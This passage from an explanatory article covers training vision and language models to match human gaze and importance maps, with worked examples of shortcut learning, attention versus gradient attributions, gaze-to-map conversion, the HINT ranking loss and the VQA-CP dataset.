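# Supervising model attention with human gaze and importance annotations

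## What does it mean to supervise a model's attention with human attention?

Human attention supervision is a group of machine-learning methods that use records of what people look at or mark as important to influence which parts of an input a model relies on. A model here is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the program's outputs match a set of labelled examples. For a photo classifier, the examples are photos with labels such as "cow". The label gives the right answer but doesn't specify which part of the photo the model should base it on.

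People can supply that missing information. An eye tracker can record their fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot, typically about a fifth of a second long), or annotators can mark the relevant regions or words by hand. Researchers turn these records into a human importance map, which scores every image region or word. They then add a term to the training objective that penalizes disagreement with the map. They have tried this on models that answer questions about images, classify text or photos, interpret video and control robots. Some hope for a model that fails less often when conditions change, and others hope for one whose decisions people can inspect. Progress on one goal does not guarantee progress on the other.

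### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

Models often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but stop predicting it when conditions change. This failure motivates the use of human data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples, including a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to recognize hospital-specific marks, such as a metal token visible on the scan, and combined them with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

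The usual way of testing a model cannot reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because developers randomly split one dataset into training and test sets, which then contain the same coincidences. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution accuracy. To expose a shortcut, developers need to measure out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data whose statistics differ from those of the training data.

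In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one place. It misclassified 19% of pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% of pictures from new locations in the same region.

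Models can also take a shortcut in visual question answering, the task of answering a free-form question about an image, because they can often guess the answer from the question alone. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that answers "yellow" whenever it is asked about the colour of bananas, even when the bananas in the picture are green. The VQA-CP dataset penalizes this shortcut by giving training and test questions different answer statistics. For example, the most common answer to "What sport...?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. A standard model of the time scored 62.85% on the ordinary version of the data and 39.49% on VQA-CP. Researchers call the missing ability visual grounding, which means basing an answer on the image regions relevant to the question.

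Larger models still have this problem. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, showed models ordinary pictures and altered ones that contradict common expectations, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and when it was wrong about an altered one, it nearly always gave the answer that is usually true. The prompts deliberately mentioned the usual case first, so these figures overstate the error rate in everyday use. Backgrounds also still mislead recent models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models reporting absent objects because such objects usually appear in that kind of scene.

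### Attention weights and attributions

To compare a model with a human importance map, researchers need a map from the model, which they can get in two main ways.

Attention weights are numbers inside a model that set how much each word or image region contributes to a combined representation. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, each part of the input has a vector called a key and another called a value. The model compares a query vector (computed, say, from the question) with every key, which gives one score per part. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model averages the values using those weights. In symbols, with Q, K and V for queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

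attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If three image regions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Plotted over the image, such weights form a heat map that looks much like a record of gaze. This resemblance can mislead, because the weights describe one step of the computation, and later layers may make little use of its output.

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input influenced the model's output. The simplest kind is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. Changing a pixel with a large gradient would shift the prediction. Gradients take the whole network into account, but Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out in *Right for the Right Reasons* that they can be too small to be informative when the model is already very confident, even for the features that made it confident.

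### The training recipe

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's current outputs are. Human attention supervision adds a second number to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × alignment loss

Alongside the task loss, which measures wrong answers, an alignment loss measures disagreement between the human importance map and the model's attention weights or attributions. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version for robot control. It converts an operator's gaze into a distribution G over patches of the camera image and penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between G and the model's attention S over the same patches, which is the sum over patches of G × log(G/S). The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows large when the model gives little weight to a patch where the operator looked often.

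Ross and colleagues instead have annotators mark what is irrelevant, and the loss penalizes large gradients there. They preferred this because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, but the gradient on an irrelevant one should be close to zero.

The coefficient λ sets how much weight training gives to matching the human attention map relative to performing the task. When λ is zero, the human data has no effect, and when it is very high, the model learns to reproduce the map but performs the task poorly. The useful range can evidently be narrow. When Pani and colleagues tested six robot tasks, average success was 59.5% without gaze, 73.5% at λ = 0.001, 58.0% at λ = 0.01 and 38.0% at λ = 10.

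Values of λ from different papers are not comparable because they depend on the scale of each loss. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which brought their two loss terms to a similar size. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the task loss by λ, so a higher value in their work means less human influence.

Most of these methods need human data only during training because gaze recordings are rarely available when someone uses a model, as Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025) note in their review, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers discard everything related to gaze after training and what the model learned from gaze remains in its parameters.

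One exception is the method in *Gaze Prompts* (2026), which predicts where a person would look and draws a crosshair there on the robot's camera image, both in training and during use. On one task, removing the crosshair during use lowered success from 72% to 58% over 50 attempts, close to the 60% achieved by a variant that used gaze only in training.

### A worked example: the cow and the grass

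Suppose that in a collection of training photos every cow stands on grass, and no photo without a cow contains any grass. A very simple classifier receives two numbers for each photo. The number c is +1 if a cow's shape is visible and −1 if not; g is +1 if there is grass and −1 if not. The classifier computes a score

s = w_c × c + w_g × g

and converts it into a probability of "cow" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training has to choose the two weights.

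In every training photo, c equals g. The score is w_c + w_g for each cow photo and the negative of that sum for every other photo, so the task loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A classifier with all its weight on the cow fits the data as well as one with all its weight on the grass, and adding more photos of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

An annotator marks the grass as irrelevant. The gradient of the score with respect to g measures how sensitive the score is to the grass. This gradient is w_g, so the penalty can be λ × w_g². The table compares three classifiers, each with weights that sum to 4, using λ = 0.1. The task loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct label).

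| Classifier | w_c | w_g | Task loss | Total loss | P("cow"), cow on a beach | P("cow"), empty pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow only | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 98% | 2% |
| Half and half | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 50% | 50% |
| Grass only | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 1.618 | 2% | 98% |

The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the cow. On the beach, where c is +1 and g is −1, a classifier that relied on g instead would miss the cow.

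Ordinary regularization would not have singled out the cow. A common form penalizes all weights alike, here through w_c² + w_g², and for a fixed sum of the weights that penalty is smallest when they are equal. It therefore selects the half-and-half classifier, which can only guess on beach images. The preference for the cow comes from the annotation. If the annotator had wrongly marked the cow as irrelevant, the same procedure would have produced the grass classifier.

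In the example, the tie is exact, so any λ above zero breaks it without reducing accuracy. In real photos, however, grass is useful evidence when fog half hides the animal, so suppressing it reduces in-distribution accuracy somewhat, and λ determines by how much.

Ross and colleagues ran an experiment with almost this structure. They generated tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule in every run. When they penalized gradients at the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

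They also added grey patches to images of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An unpenalized network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, compared with 98% and 96% without the patches. Penalizing sensitivity to the patches solved the problem. In both cases the experimenters knew exactly where the shortcut was, but people working with ordinary photos usually don't.

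### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Heat maps of attention weights or attributions are also used to explain a model's output. These explanations can be judged by their plausibility, which is how closely they match the evidence people consider relevant, and by their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what the output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

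The grass classifier shows how easily this can happen. A second program, trained on human importance maps, could be attached to it to draw a heat map over each photo. For a cow in a pasture, the program highlights the cow. This heat map is plausible to people but unfaithful to the classifier, which relies on the grass. The classifier still gives "cow" a probability of 98% when the cow is erased and the grass is kept, but only 2% when the grass is erased and the cow is kept.

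An alignment loss directly rewards plausibility. Faithfulness may also improve, depending on whether training changes what the model's output relies on or only changes the attention map. People cannot tell which happened by looking at the map because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use tests such as erasing the highlighted parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. These tests are proxies for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

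Explanations can also be unfaithful when a model has not been trained on human maps. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, built two models with the same architecture. One had learned to use spatial relations ("Is there any red circle left of a blue pentagon?"), while the other could answer by matching only colours and shapes. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two models.

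### Five claims and their tests

A paper on human attention supervision may report that its model "attends like a human" without explaining the phrase. The phrase could mean at least five different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model's map looks more human | Correlate it with human importance maps for new inputs |
| The model is more accurate | Compare in-distribution accuracy with and without the alignment loss |
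| The model is more robust | Make the same comparison on out-of-distribution data |
| The model uses the right evidence | Remove or alter the regions that *people* marked, and check that the output responds as it should |
| The explanation is true | Remove the regions that the *explanation* ranks highest, and check that the output changes |

The last two are easy to confuse. If a classifier relies on grass to identify something else, a heat map that highlights the grass is an accurate explanation, even though the classifier is using the wrong evidence.

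None of the five tests shows that an improvement came from the human data. Researchers need a random-cue control to show that, which means repeating the same training with random scores in place of the human map.

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) measured several of these properties on the same models, using questions about computer-generated scenes, and found that they did not all improve together. The full method, which combines an alignment loss with three other terms based on human annotations, raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 36.80% to 43.78%, in-distribution accuracy from 71.37% to 72.82%, and accuracy when the model received only the relevant regions from 48.82% to 76.65%. But the model's attributions came to resemble the human maps less, with the rank correlation falling from 0.29 to 0.23. The alignment loss alone raised that correlation to 0.37, the highest of any variant,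 but out-of-distribution accuracy reached only 41.61%.

Even using the right evidence was a poor guide to robustness. Across many models, in-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding Ying and colleagues' measures of evidence use did not improve the prediction.

An earlier result, from the camera-trap study, suggests the same thing. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rate fell everywhere but was still 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones.

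## How is human attention recorded and turned into a training target?

An alignment loss needs a human importance map in the same format as the model's, with one score per word, image patch or detected object. The methods researchers use to record human attention and convert it into scores affect what the model learns to match.

### Sources of human data

The most direct record comes from an eye tracker, which films the eyes and calculates where on the screen they point. For *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) used a tracker that takes 2,000 measurements a second to record 49 people as they read questions about images and looked for the answers. Newman, McNamara and colleagues (2020) estimate in *TurkEyes* that participants' time costs about 2 cents per person per image, since someone paid $20 for an hour can view around 1,000 images. The obstacles are the expensive equipment and,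 as Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, privacy concerns.

Many researchers collect a substitute for gaze recordings over the internet. In a deblurring task, people see a blurred image and use the mouse to sharpen the parts they want to inspect. The blur loosely imitates peripheral vision, so the clicks should land roughly where the eyes would have gone. Annotators can also paint over the regions they consider important in an image or highlight the relevant words in a text. Researchers usually call the highlighted words a rationale.

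Some attention maps reuse existing annotations and require no new human work. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to train an image captioning model, but no human attention maps existed for captions, so they used object outlines from COCO, a collection of photos in which annotators had traced everyday objects. They linked 830 caption words, such as "child" and "woman", to COCO's 80 object categories. The outlines show where an object is, but not which part of it a person would need to see.

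In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) also derived targets from existing object annotations, with one target for each reasoning step. For a question about a bag to the left of a girl in jeans, the targets are the jeans, the girl and the bag in turn. If a question mentions an object that isn't in the picture, and so has no box, they used the objects in the scene that most often appear alongside the missing one. This fallback is a reasonable guess about where to search rather than a record of human behavior.

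Finally, a model can learn from a small set of human maps and predict the rest. In visual question answering, the Human Attention Network predicts maps for unannotated images. For text, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe models that predict either a sequence of fixations or the reading time of each word. These predictions are much more accurate when the training recordings come from a similar task.

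The table gives approximate costs, with the prices taken from Newman and colleagues.

| Source | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | $0.02 per person and image, plus equipment and lab visits | Where the eyes paused |
| Deblurring with a mouse | $0.45 per image for 15 people | Where people chose to see detail |
| Painted regions | $3.00 per image for 30 people | What people judged important after seeing everything |
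| Existing object outlines | No new annotation | Where a named object is |
| Predicted maps | Computing time, once there is human data to learn from | Where a model expects people to look |

These methods produce different maps. Newman and colleagues compared them on 35 photos. Eye-tracking maps from one half of the viewers had a correlation of 0.86 with those from the other half, while the correlation with eye tracking was 0.62 for deblurring and 0.51 for painted regions. Gaze concentrated on details such as faces and hands, whereas annotators painted whole objects evenly. Newman and colleagues attribute this to the difference between salience (what catches the eye) and importance (what people consider relevant on reflection). Importance is arguably closer to what developers want if they aim to tell a model which evidence to use, so the lower correlation doesn't make painted regions a worse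 training target.

### How VQA-HAT was made

The best-known collection of human attention maps for visual question answering is VQA-HAT, introduced by Das, Agrawal and colleagues in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). They showed each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a question with a blurred image. Workers rubbed the mouse over regions to sharpen them, and rubbing the same place again made it sharper.

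Das and colleagues tried three versions of the image-sharpening task. In one, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. For example, a worker who had uncovered two players would answer "2" and miss the third. In another, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough of the image for someone else to answer the question. The third version added the original, sharp image, which made the task confusing because workers had to imagine a person who couldn't see what they saw.

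To compare the versions, the researchers showed the partly sharpened images to other people and asked them the questions. Accuracy was 75.2% when the workers who sharpened the images had not seen the answer, 78.7% when they had seen it, and 71.2% when they had seen both the answer and the original image. It was 80.0% with the full, sharp image. Das and colleagues therefore judged the version with the answer but not the original to be the best. A map made this way shows what a worker thought another person would need to see. Selvaraju and colleagues instead describe the maps as the regions that people deblurred until they could confidently answer, which fits only the version without the answer.

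The accuracy test shows that the sharpened regions were nearly sufficient, but it can't show that all of them were necessary. Das and colleagues note that any larger region containing the relevant one would also pass.

About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions and 1,374 of the 121,512 validation questions. The researchers collected three maps for each of these validation questions. To measure agreement, they shrank each map to a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the cells by score and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

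| Compared with a human map | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Predicted gaze of people viewing the image without a question | 0.497 |
| A blob in the centre of the image | 0.458 |
| Attention weights of two 2016 models | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| Random map | 0.000 |

The models clearly did not attend where people did, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because a fixed central blob, which ignores both the image and the question, was closer to the human maps than either model. The middle of an image is a good guess for where people will look because photographers put interesting things there and people ask questions about them. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the blob, the gaze predictor's correlation fell to −0.063 and the better model's to 0.114. A moderately high correlation with human maps is therefore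 weak evidence of grounding unless researchers also report the score of a central blob.

Real gaze differs from these maps in other ways. On images in both datasets, Sood and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.612 between VQA-HAT and their eye-tracking maps, compared with 0.769 between different people's eye-tracking maps. The mouse maps seemed to cover too much of the image. One likely cause, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025), is that people sometimes sharpen irrelevant regions. *Saliency Revisited* (2017) also found that eye tracking gave more weight to faces than to motion, while mouse tracking did the reverse. However, training a gaze predictor on mouse data instead of eye-tracking data made no severe difference.

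### From reading times to word scores

For text, gaze data starts as a list of each reader's fixations, which software assigns to words. Researchers then choose a measure. Total reading time adds up all fixations on a word, including those made when the reader returns to it. Mean fixation duration divides that total by the number of fixations, so a second look doesn't necessarily raise it.

Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence classification with human attention*, used mean fixation duration, which they selected by trying several measures. Their data came from 10 people who read newspaper articles and 12 who read separate sentences. They averaged each word's value over readers and then rescaled it:

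score = (duration − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Durations in the two corpora were rescaled separately because people read isolated sentences differently from long articles. The shortest duration in each corpus became 0 and the longest became 1.

In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) instead divided a reader's total time on each word by that reader's time on the whole text, then averaged these shares over readers. The example below applies both conversions to invented data in which each reader fixates a word at most once, so the two measures are equal. A skipped word counts as zero.

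| | The | plot | was | incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0 ms | 200 ms | 0 ms | 300 ms |
| Reader B | 0 ms | 240 ms | 160 ms | 400 ms |
| Average | 0 ms | 220 ms | 80 ms | 350 ms |
| Rescaled, if averages in the corpus range from 0 to 400 ms | 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Average share of reading time | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Shares add up to one, as attention weights do, so a slow reader has no more influence than a fast one. With rescaled durations, every word in a difficult sentence can have a high score.

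### From fixations to image patches

For images, software first groups the tracker's raw measurements into fixations. A fixation is a point, but people see clearly in a small area around it, and the tracker may be slightly off. Researchers therefore place a Gaussian, a smooth bump, on every fixation and add the bumps together. The map value at position x, with fixations at f₁, f₂ and so on, is

M(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖x − fᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

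The number σ sets the width of the bump. Sood et al. and Chen et al. both set it to about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. With σ at one degree, the bump has a height of 1 at the fixation, 0.61 one degree away and 0.14 two degrees away.

Developers then normalize the map. Chen and colleagues scaled theirs to between 0 and 1. For a loss that compares two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, developers divide by the map's sum instead. They also have to pool the map into the model's patches by adding up the values within each patch. If the bumps are narrow and two fixations fall on one patch and one on another, those patches receive about 0.67 and 0.33, and the rest receive almost nothing. With video or several cameras, developers must also match each fixation to the right frame and view.

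Eye-tracking errors matter more when patches are small. The images in VQA-MHUG were at most 11.5 degrees tall, so each cell of a 14 × 14 grid was at most about 0.8 degrees tall. The average tracking error was 0.62 degrees, enough to move many fixations into a neighbouring cell. Smoothing and averaging over viewers reduce this problem but also blur the boundaries of small objects.

### From maps to detected objects

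Many models for visual question answering don't use a regular grid. A separate detector first proposes boxes around likely objects, and the model attends to those. Selvaraju and colleagues convert a human map into one score per box:

score = inside / (inside + outside)

Here "inside" is the mean map value within the box and "outside" is the mean value over the rest of the image. If the means are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A box that received the same average attention as its surroundings scores 0.5. Because the formula uses means, a large box doesn't score higher just because of its size. A larger box that includes some ignored background, with means of 0.3 and 0.2, scores only 0.6.

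The scores don't add up to one, and several overlapping boxes can all score highly. They also depend on the detector, since an object the detector misses has no box to score.

Chen and colleagues start from annotated object boxes rather than a heat map. For each detected box, they calculate its overlap with every relevant object, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They add up each detected box's overlaps, then divide by the sum for all detected boxes to get its target weight. If there is one relevant object and three detected boxes overlap it by 0.8, 0.4 and 0, their target weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

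### Why gaze is an imperfect record of relevance

Even a perfect conversion of gaze into a training target would preserve the problems of the recording. People spend longer on words that are hard to process, whether or not those words matter for the task. *WebQAmGaze* (2023), a collection of webcam recordings of people reading, shows the well-known effect that longer words take more time to read. Rare words also take longer, so Barrett and colleagues ran a control that used word frequency in place of gaze. In a review that says "The Mesopotamian scenes were not good", readers would probably spend the most time on "Mesopotamian" and might skip "not", which is short and common but reverses the meaning.

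Long reading can also be a sign of doubt. Brandl and colleagues found that the longer people spent on a text, the more likely they were to answer the question about it incorrectly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow people as they chose between two pieces of text, and found that longer reading times were associated with lower agreement between annotators. Alacam and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, found that gaze patterns indicate uncertainty and subjective evaluation. A training target that treats all reading time as relevance therefore mixes relevance with uncertainty and subjective evaluation.

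People need time to find what they are looking for in an image. Chen and colleagues showed each image for three seconds and compared the gaze maps for two different questions about it. The rank correlation between the maps fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.536 in the next and 0.439 in the last. Viewers evidently began with an overview that depended little on the question. A model trained to match a map built from all three seconds is therefore also trained to match that overview.

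People also look at things that they then reject, or that mislead them. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, viewers who answered incorrectly had looked at an eye-catching skirt instead of the relevant objects. For steps that required reading off an attribute such as colour, gaze on the relevant objects was 4.2 standard deviations above the map's average among people who answered correctly and 2.0 among those who didn't. Of 1,422 questions, 934 received both correct and incorrect answers, so averaging over all viewers often mixes useful gaze with misdirected gaze. Chen and colleagues could separate the two because they recorded answers and gaze from the same people.

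The opposite error occurs when people use information from peripheral vision, which leaves no fixation. A viewer may recognize a beach at a glance and look only at the person on it. Sood and colleagues' data suggest that this loss is often small. They hid everything outside the gaze maps in 300 images and showed the masked images to two new participants. These participants answered 62.43% of questions correctly, compared with 63.87% for people who saw the full images. The check is rough because it had only two participants, and the smoothed maps also showed them some of the area around each fixation.

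Webcams would make gaze much cheaper to collect, but they add a good deal of error. Brandl and colleagues tested 10 people with the same laptop and lighting. The software measured its accuracy by having people look at known points, and scores ranged from 11% to 70%. The average was 54% for people without glasses and 20% for the four who wore them.

### How well gaze matches explicit rationales

Marking rationales is slow, so *WebQAmGaze* proposes using gaze instead. Annotators would only have to read, and software would use their gaze to identify which words mattered. Brandl and colleagues tested this idea on the paper's recordings. Participants read English, Spanish or German passages to find the answer to a question, and the rationale was the span of words that contained the answer.

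The researchers measured how well reading time separated the answer from the rest of the passage. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen answer word received a larger share of reading time than a randomly chosen other word, so guessing gives 50%. The average was around 60% for English and Spanish and around 70% for German. The German figure comes from only 19 participants, and the German answers were shorter, which made them easier to detect. The models' attributions generally matched the marked answer words better than human gaze did, and the best attribution method scored between about 67% and 96% on models trained on this kind of question.

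Poor recording explains part of the weak match. On a subset of the English texts, 19 unpaid volunteers had better webcam accuracy than the paid online workers, and the volunteers' median score was 77% to 81%. A better camera wouldn't remove every difference, because people have to read a passage until they find the answer, and reading time was a weaker indicator of the answer when it came later in the text.

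Gaze did better at the less demanding task of ranking explanation methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by how closely each matched the human data, once using rationales and once using gaze. The two rankings correlated significantly for 9 of 12 combinations of model and language. Averaging over many texts partly cancels random errors but not systematic ones. Attention weights from a model's first layer tended to rank higher with gaze, whereas gradient-based attributions, which earlier work had found more faithful, generally ranked higher with rationales. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze cannot yet fully replace high-quality rationales, but is useful where collecting them isn't feasible.

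## Should training act on attention weights or on gradients?

An alignment loss can act on a model's attention weights or on gradient-based attributions. Attention weights are convenient because the model already computes them and they have the same form as a human attention map. Gradient-based attributions are harder to train, but they also reflect what happens after the attention step. Researchers tried both in visual question answering between 2017 and 2019. Their models are long out of date, and later work has changed how people interpret the results, but many newer methods still build on these studies.

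### Training attention weights directly

Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017) made an early large-scale attempt in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*. VQA-HAT has human attention maps for only about a tenth of the questions in the original VQA dataset, so they first trained a Human Attention Network to predict the missing maps. This network takes an image and a question and produces three rough attention maps on a 14 × 14 grid, which a small recurrent network reads one after another and merges. Training minimizes the squared difference between the merged map and the human one.

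The predicted maps had a mean rank correlation of 0.668 with human maps, compared with 0.623 between two people's maps. The network can score higher without judging relevance better than people do, because minimizing squared error pulls its predictions towards the average of what different people would mark, and that average is usually closer to any one person's map than a second person's map is.

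Qiao and colleagues then generated maps for every question in VQA v2, a larger dataset that pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. They used these maps to train an answering model with an extra weighted squared-error term. Accuracy rose from 61.55% to 61.66% for the model with one attention map, and from 61.84% to 61.99% for the model with two. It improved most on counting questions, by about 0.4 points. The overall gains are small enough that random variation between training runs could explain them.

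The design may also have weakened the effect. The answering model uses its attention maps to average the image features, but the extra loss compares the human-like maps with the output of another recurrent network, which takes the model's attention maps as input. That network can do part of the matching itself, so the attention weights that affect the answer can change less.

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) describes a more basic reason that attention weights can be awkward to supervise in text classification. Attention weights sum to one, while annotators mark each word as relevant or not. If they mark four words, the weights on those words cannot all be 1, and an even split gives each 0.25. Supervising the weights directly failed in the paper's experiments. The solution was to supervise the raw scores that go into the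 softmax, after mapping each one separately to a value between 0 and 1.

### Why a model can match people and still ignore the image

Suppose a model decides whether to answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of some bananas. It computes a score

s = w × v + u × q

and converts it into a probability in the same way as the cow classifier in the first section. Here q stands for the question and equals 1, and v is the attended image feature, which is the average of the region features weighted by attention. The picture has two regions. The bananas have a feature of +1 if they are yellow and −1 if they are green, and the wall behind them has a feature of 0. Nearly all bananas in the training data were yellow, so the model has learned to rely on the question, with u = 4 and w = 0.01.

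The table shows what happens for a picture of green bananas when training moves the model's attention to where people look.

| | Attention on bananas | Attention on wall | Score | P("yellow") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.999 | 98% |
| After alignment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.991 | 98% |

The attention map now looks right, but the model still calls the green bananas yellow. The alignment loss cannot fix this because w is applied after the attention weights and doesn't affect them. Only the task loss can raise w, and it does so only weakly while "yellow" is nearly always correct.

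The problem is visible in the gradient, which depends on w as well as on the attention. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to the banana feature is the attention on the bananas times w, or 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If w were 4, the gradient would be 3.6. A loss that acts on gradients can therefore change both the attention and how the model uses it.

### The UpDn model

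Most of the experiments used UpDn, short for "bottom-up and top-down", which won the 2017 VQA Challenge. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. An object detector first proposes image regions, typically 36 in the later experiments, and represents each region i by a vector vᵢ of 2,048 numbers. A recurrent network turns the question into another vector, q. A small learned function then scores each region given the question, and softmax converts the scores into attention weights aᵢ. The model combines image and question in two steps:

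v̂ = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

h = f(q) ∘ g(v̂)

The first line computes the attended image feature. In the second, f and g are learned functions, and ∘ multiplies two vectors element by element. The final layers convert h into a score for each candidate answer.

UpDn multiplies the two sources of information, whereas the banana example adds them, but UpDn's answer can also depend only on the question. This happens when g gives almost the same output for every image.

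### How HINT trains gradients

Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), a method from Selvaraju and colleagues, takes an UpDn model already trained on the task and fine-tunes it on questions that have human attention maps in VQA-HAT. Each region gets a human score between 0 and 1 that compares the map inside its box with the map outside.

The model's score for a region r is the sum of the gradients over all the numbers in the region's vector:

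importance(r) = Σₖ ∂o / ∂vᵣₖ

Here o is the model's score for the correct answer. The sum is the rate at which o changes when all the numbers in the region's vector increase equally. Selvaraju and colleagues use the correct answer even when the model predicts another one, because there are no human maps for wrong answers. Positive and negative gradients can cancel in the sum, so the formula may give a region an importance near zero even though the answer is sensitive to it.

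Gradients have no fixed scale, so comparing them directly with human scores would make little sense. HINT compares only the order. It checks every pair of regions, finds the pairs that the model ranks differently from people, and adds up the gaps in the model's scores:

ranking loss = Σ |importance(r′) − importance(r)|, over all misordered pairs

Consider three regions with these scores:

| Region | Human score | Model's importance |
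|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 |

People rank A above B, but the model ranks B above A by 0.3. The model also wrongly ranks C above A, by 0.2. People and the model both rank B above C, so that pair adds nothing, and the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The loss falls if A's importance rises or if B's and C's fall. Raising A to 0.2 and lowering B to 0.35 and C to 0.25 reduces the loss to 0.2.

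The loss also falls if all three importances shrink. Dividing them by ten leaves the order as wrong as before but cuts the loss to 0.05. A model that doesn't use the image at all has a ranking loss of zero, because every gradient is zero and so is every gap between them. The banana model's loss is also zero after its attention has moved, because its importances of 0.009 for the bananas and 0.001 for the wall are in the right order. The ranking loss penalizes putting regions in the wrong order of importance, but it doesn't by itself force the model to use the image.

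HINT keeps the task loss as well, which Selvaraju and colleagues found necessary for stable training:

total loss = ranking loss + λ × task loss

The weight on the task loss, λ, was set to 10. In tests on VQA-CP, where training and test questions have different answer statistics, accuracy was 42.0% at λ = 1, 47.7% at λ = 10 and 40.0% at λ = 100, where the human maps had little influence. The task loss penalizes a model for ignoring the image only if the training questions are hard to answer without it.

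Minimizing the ranking loss takes an extra calculation. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Here the loss itself contains gradients, so training needs the gradient of a gradient, known as a second-order gradient. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Run the model and compute the score of the correct answer.
2. Work backwards from that score to get the gradient for each region's vector.
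3. Compare the resulting importances with the human scores to get the ranking loss, and add the weighted task loss.
4. Work backwards again, this time through the gradient calculation in step 2, and adjust the parameters.

The importances depend on the whole path from a region to the answer, so step 4 can adjust the layers after the attention step as well as those before it. In the banana example, it could change w.

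### A dataset that penalizes guessing from the question

Selvaraju and colleagues used VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors") to test whether HINT reduces reliance on the question. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced VQA-CP in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA and grouped them by first few words and answer. For example, all questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another.

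An algorithm then assigns whole groups to the training set or the test set, so the same combination of opening words and answer doesn't appear in both. It chooses training groups that cover as many of the words in the test groups as possible, so a model can learn what "black" means from other kinds of question, even if "black" is never the answer to a "What color is the" question in training. The second version of the dataset, based on VQA v2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

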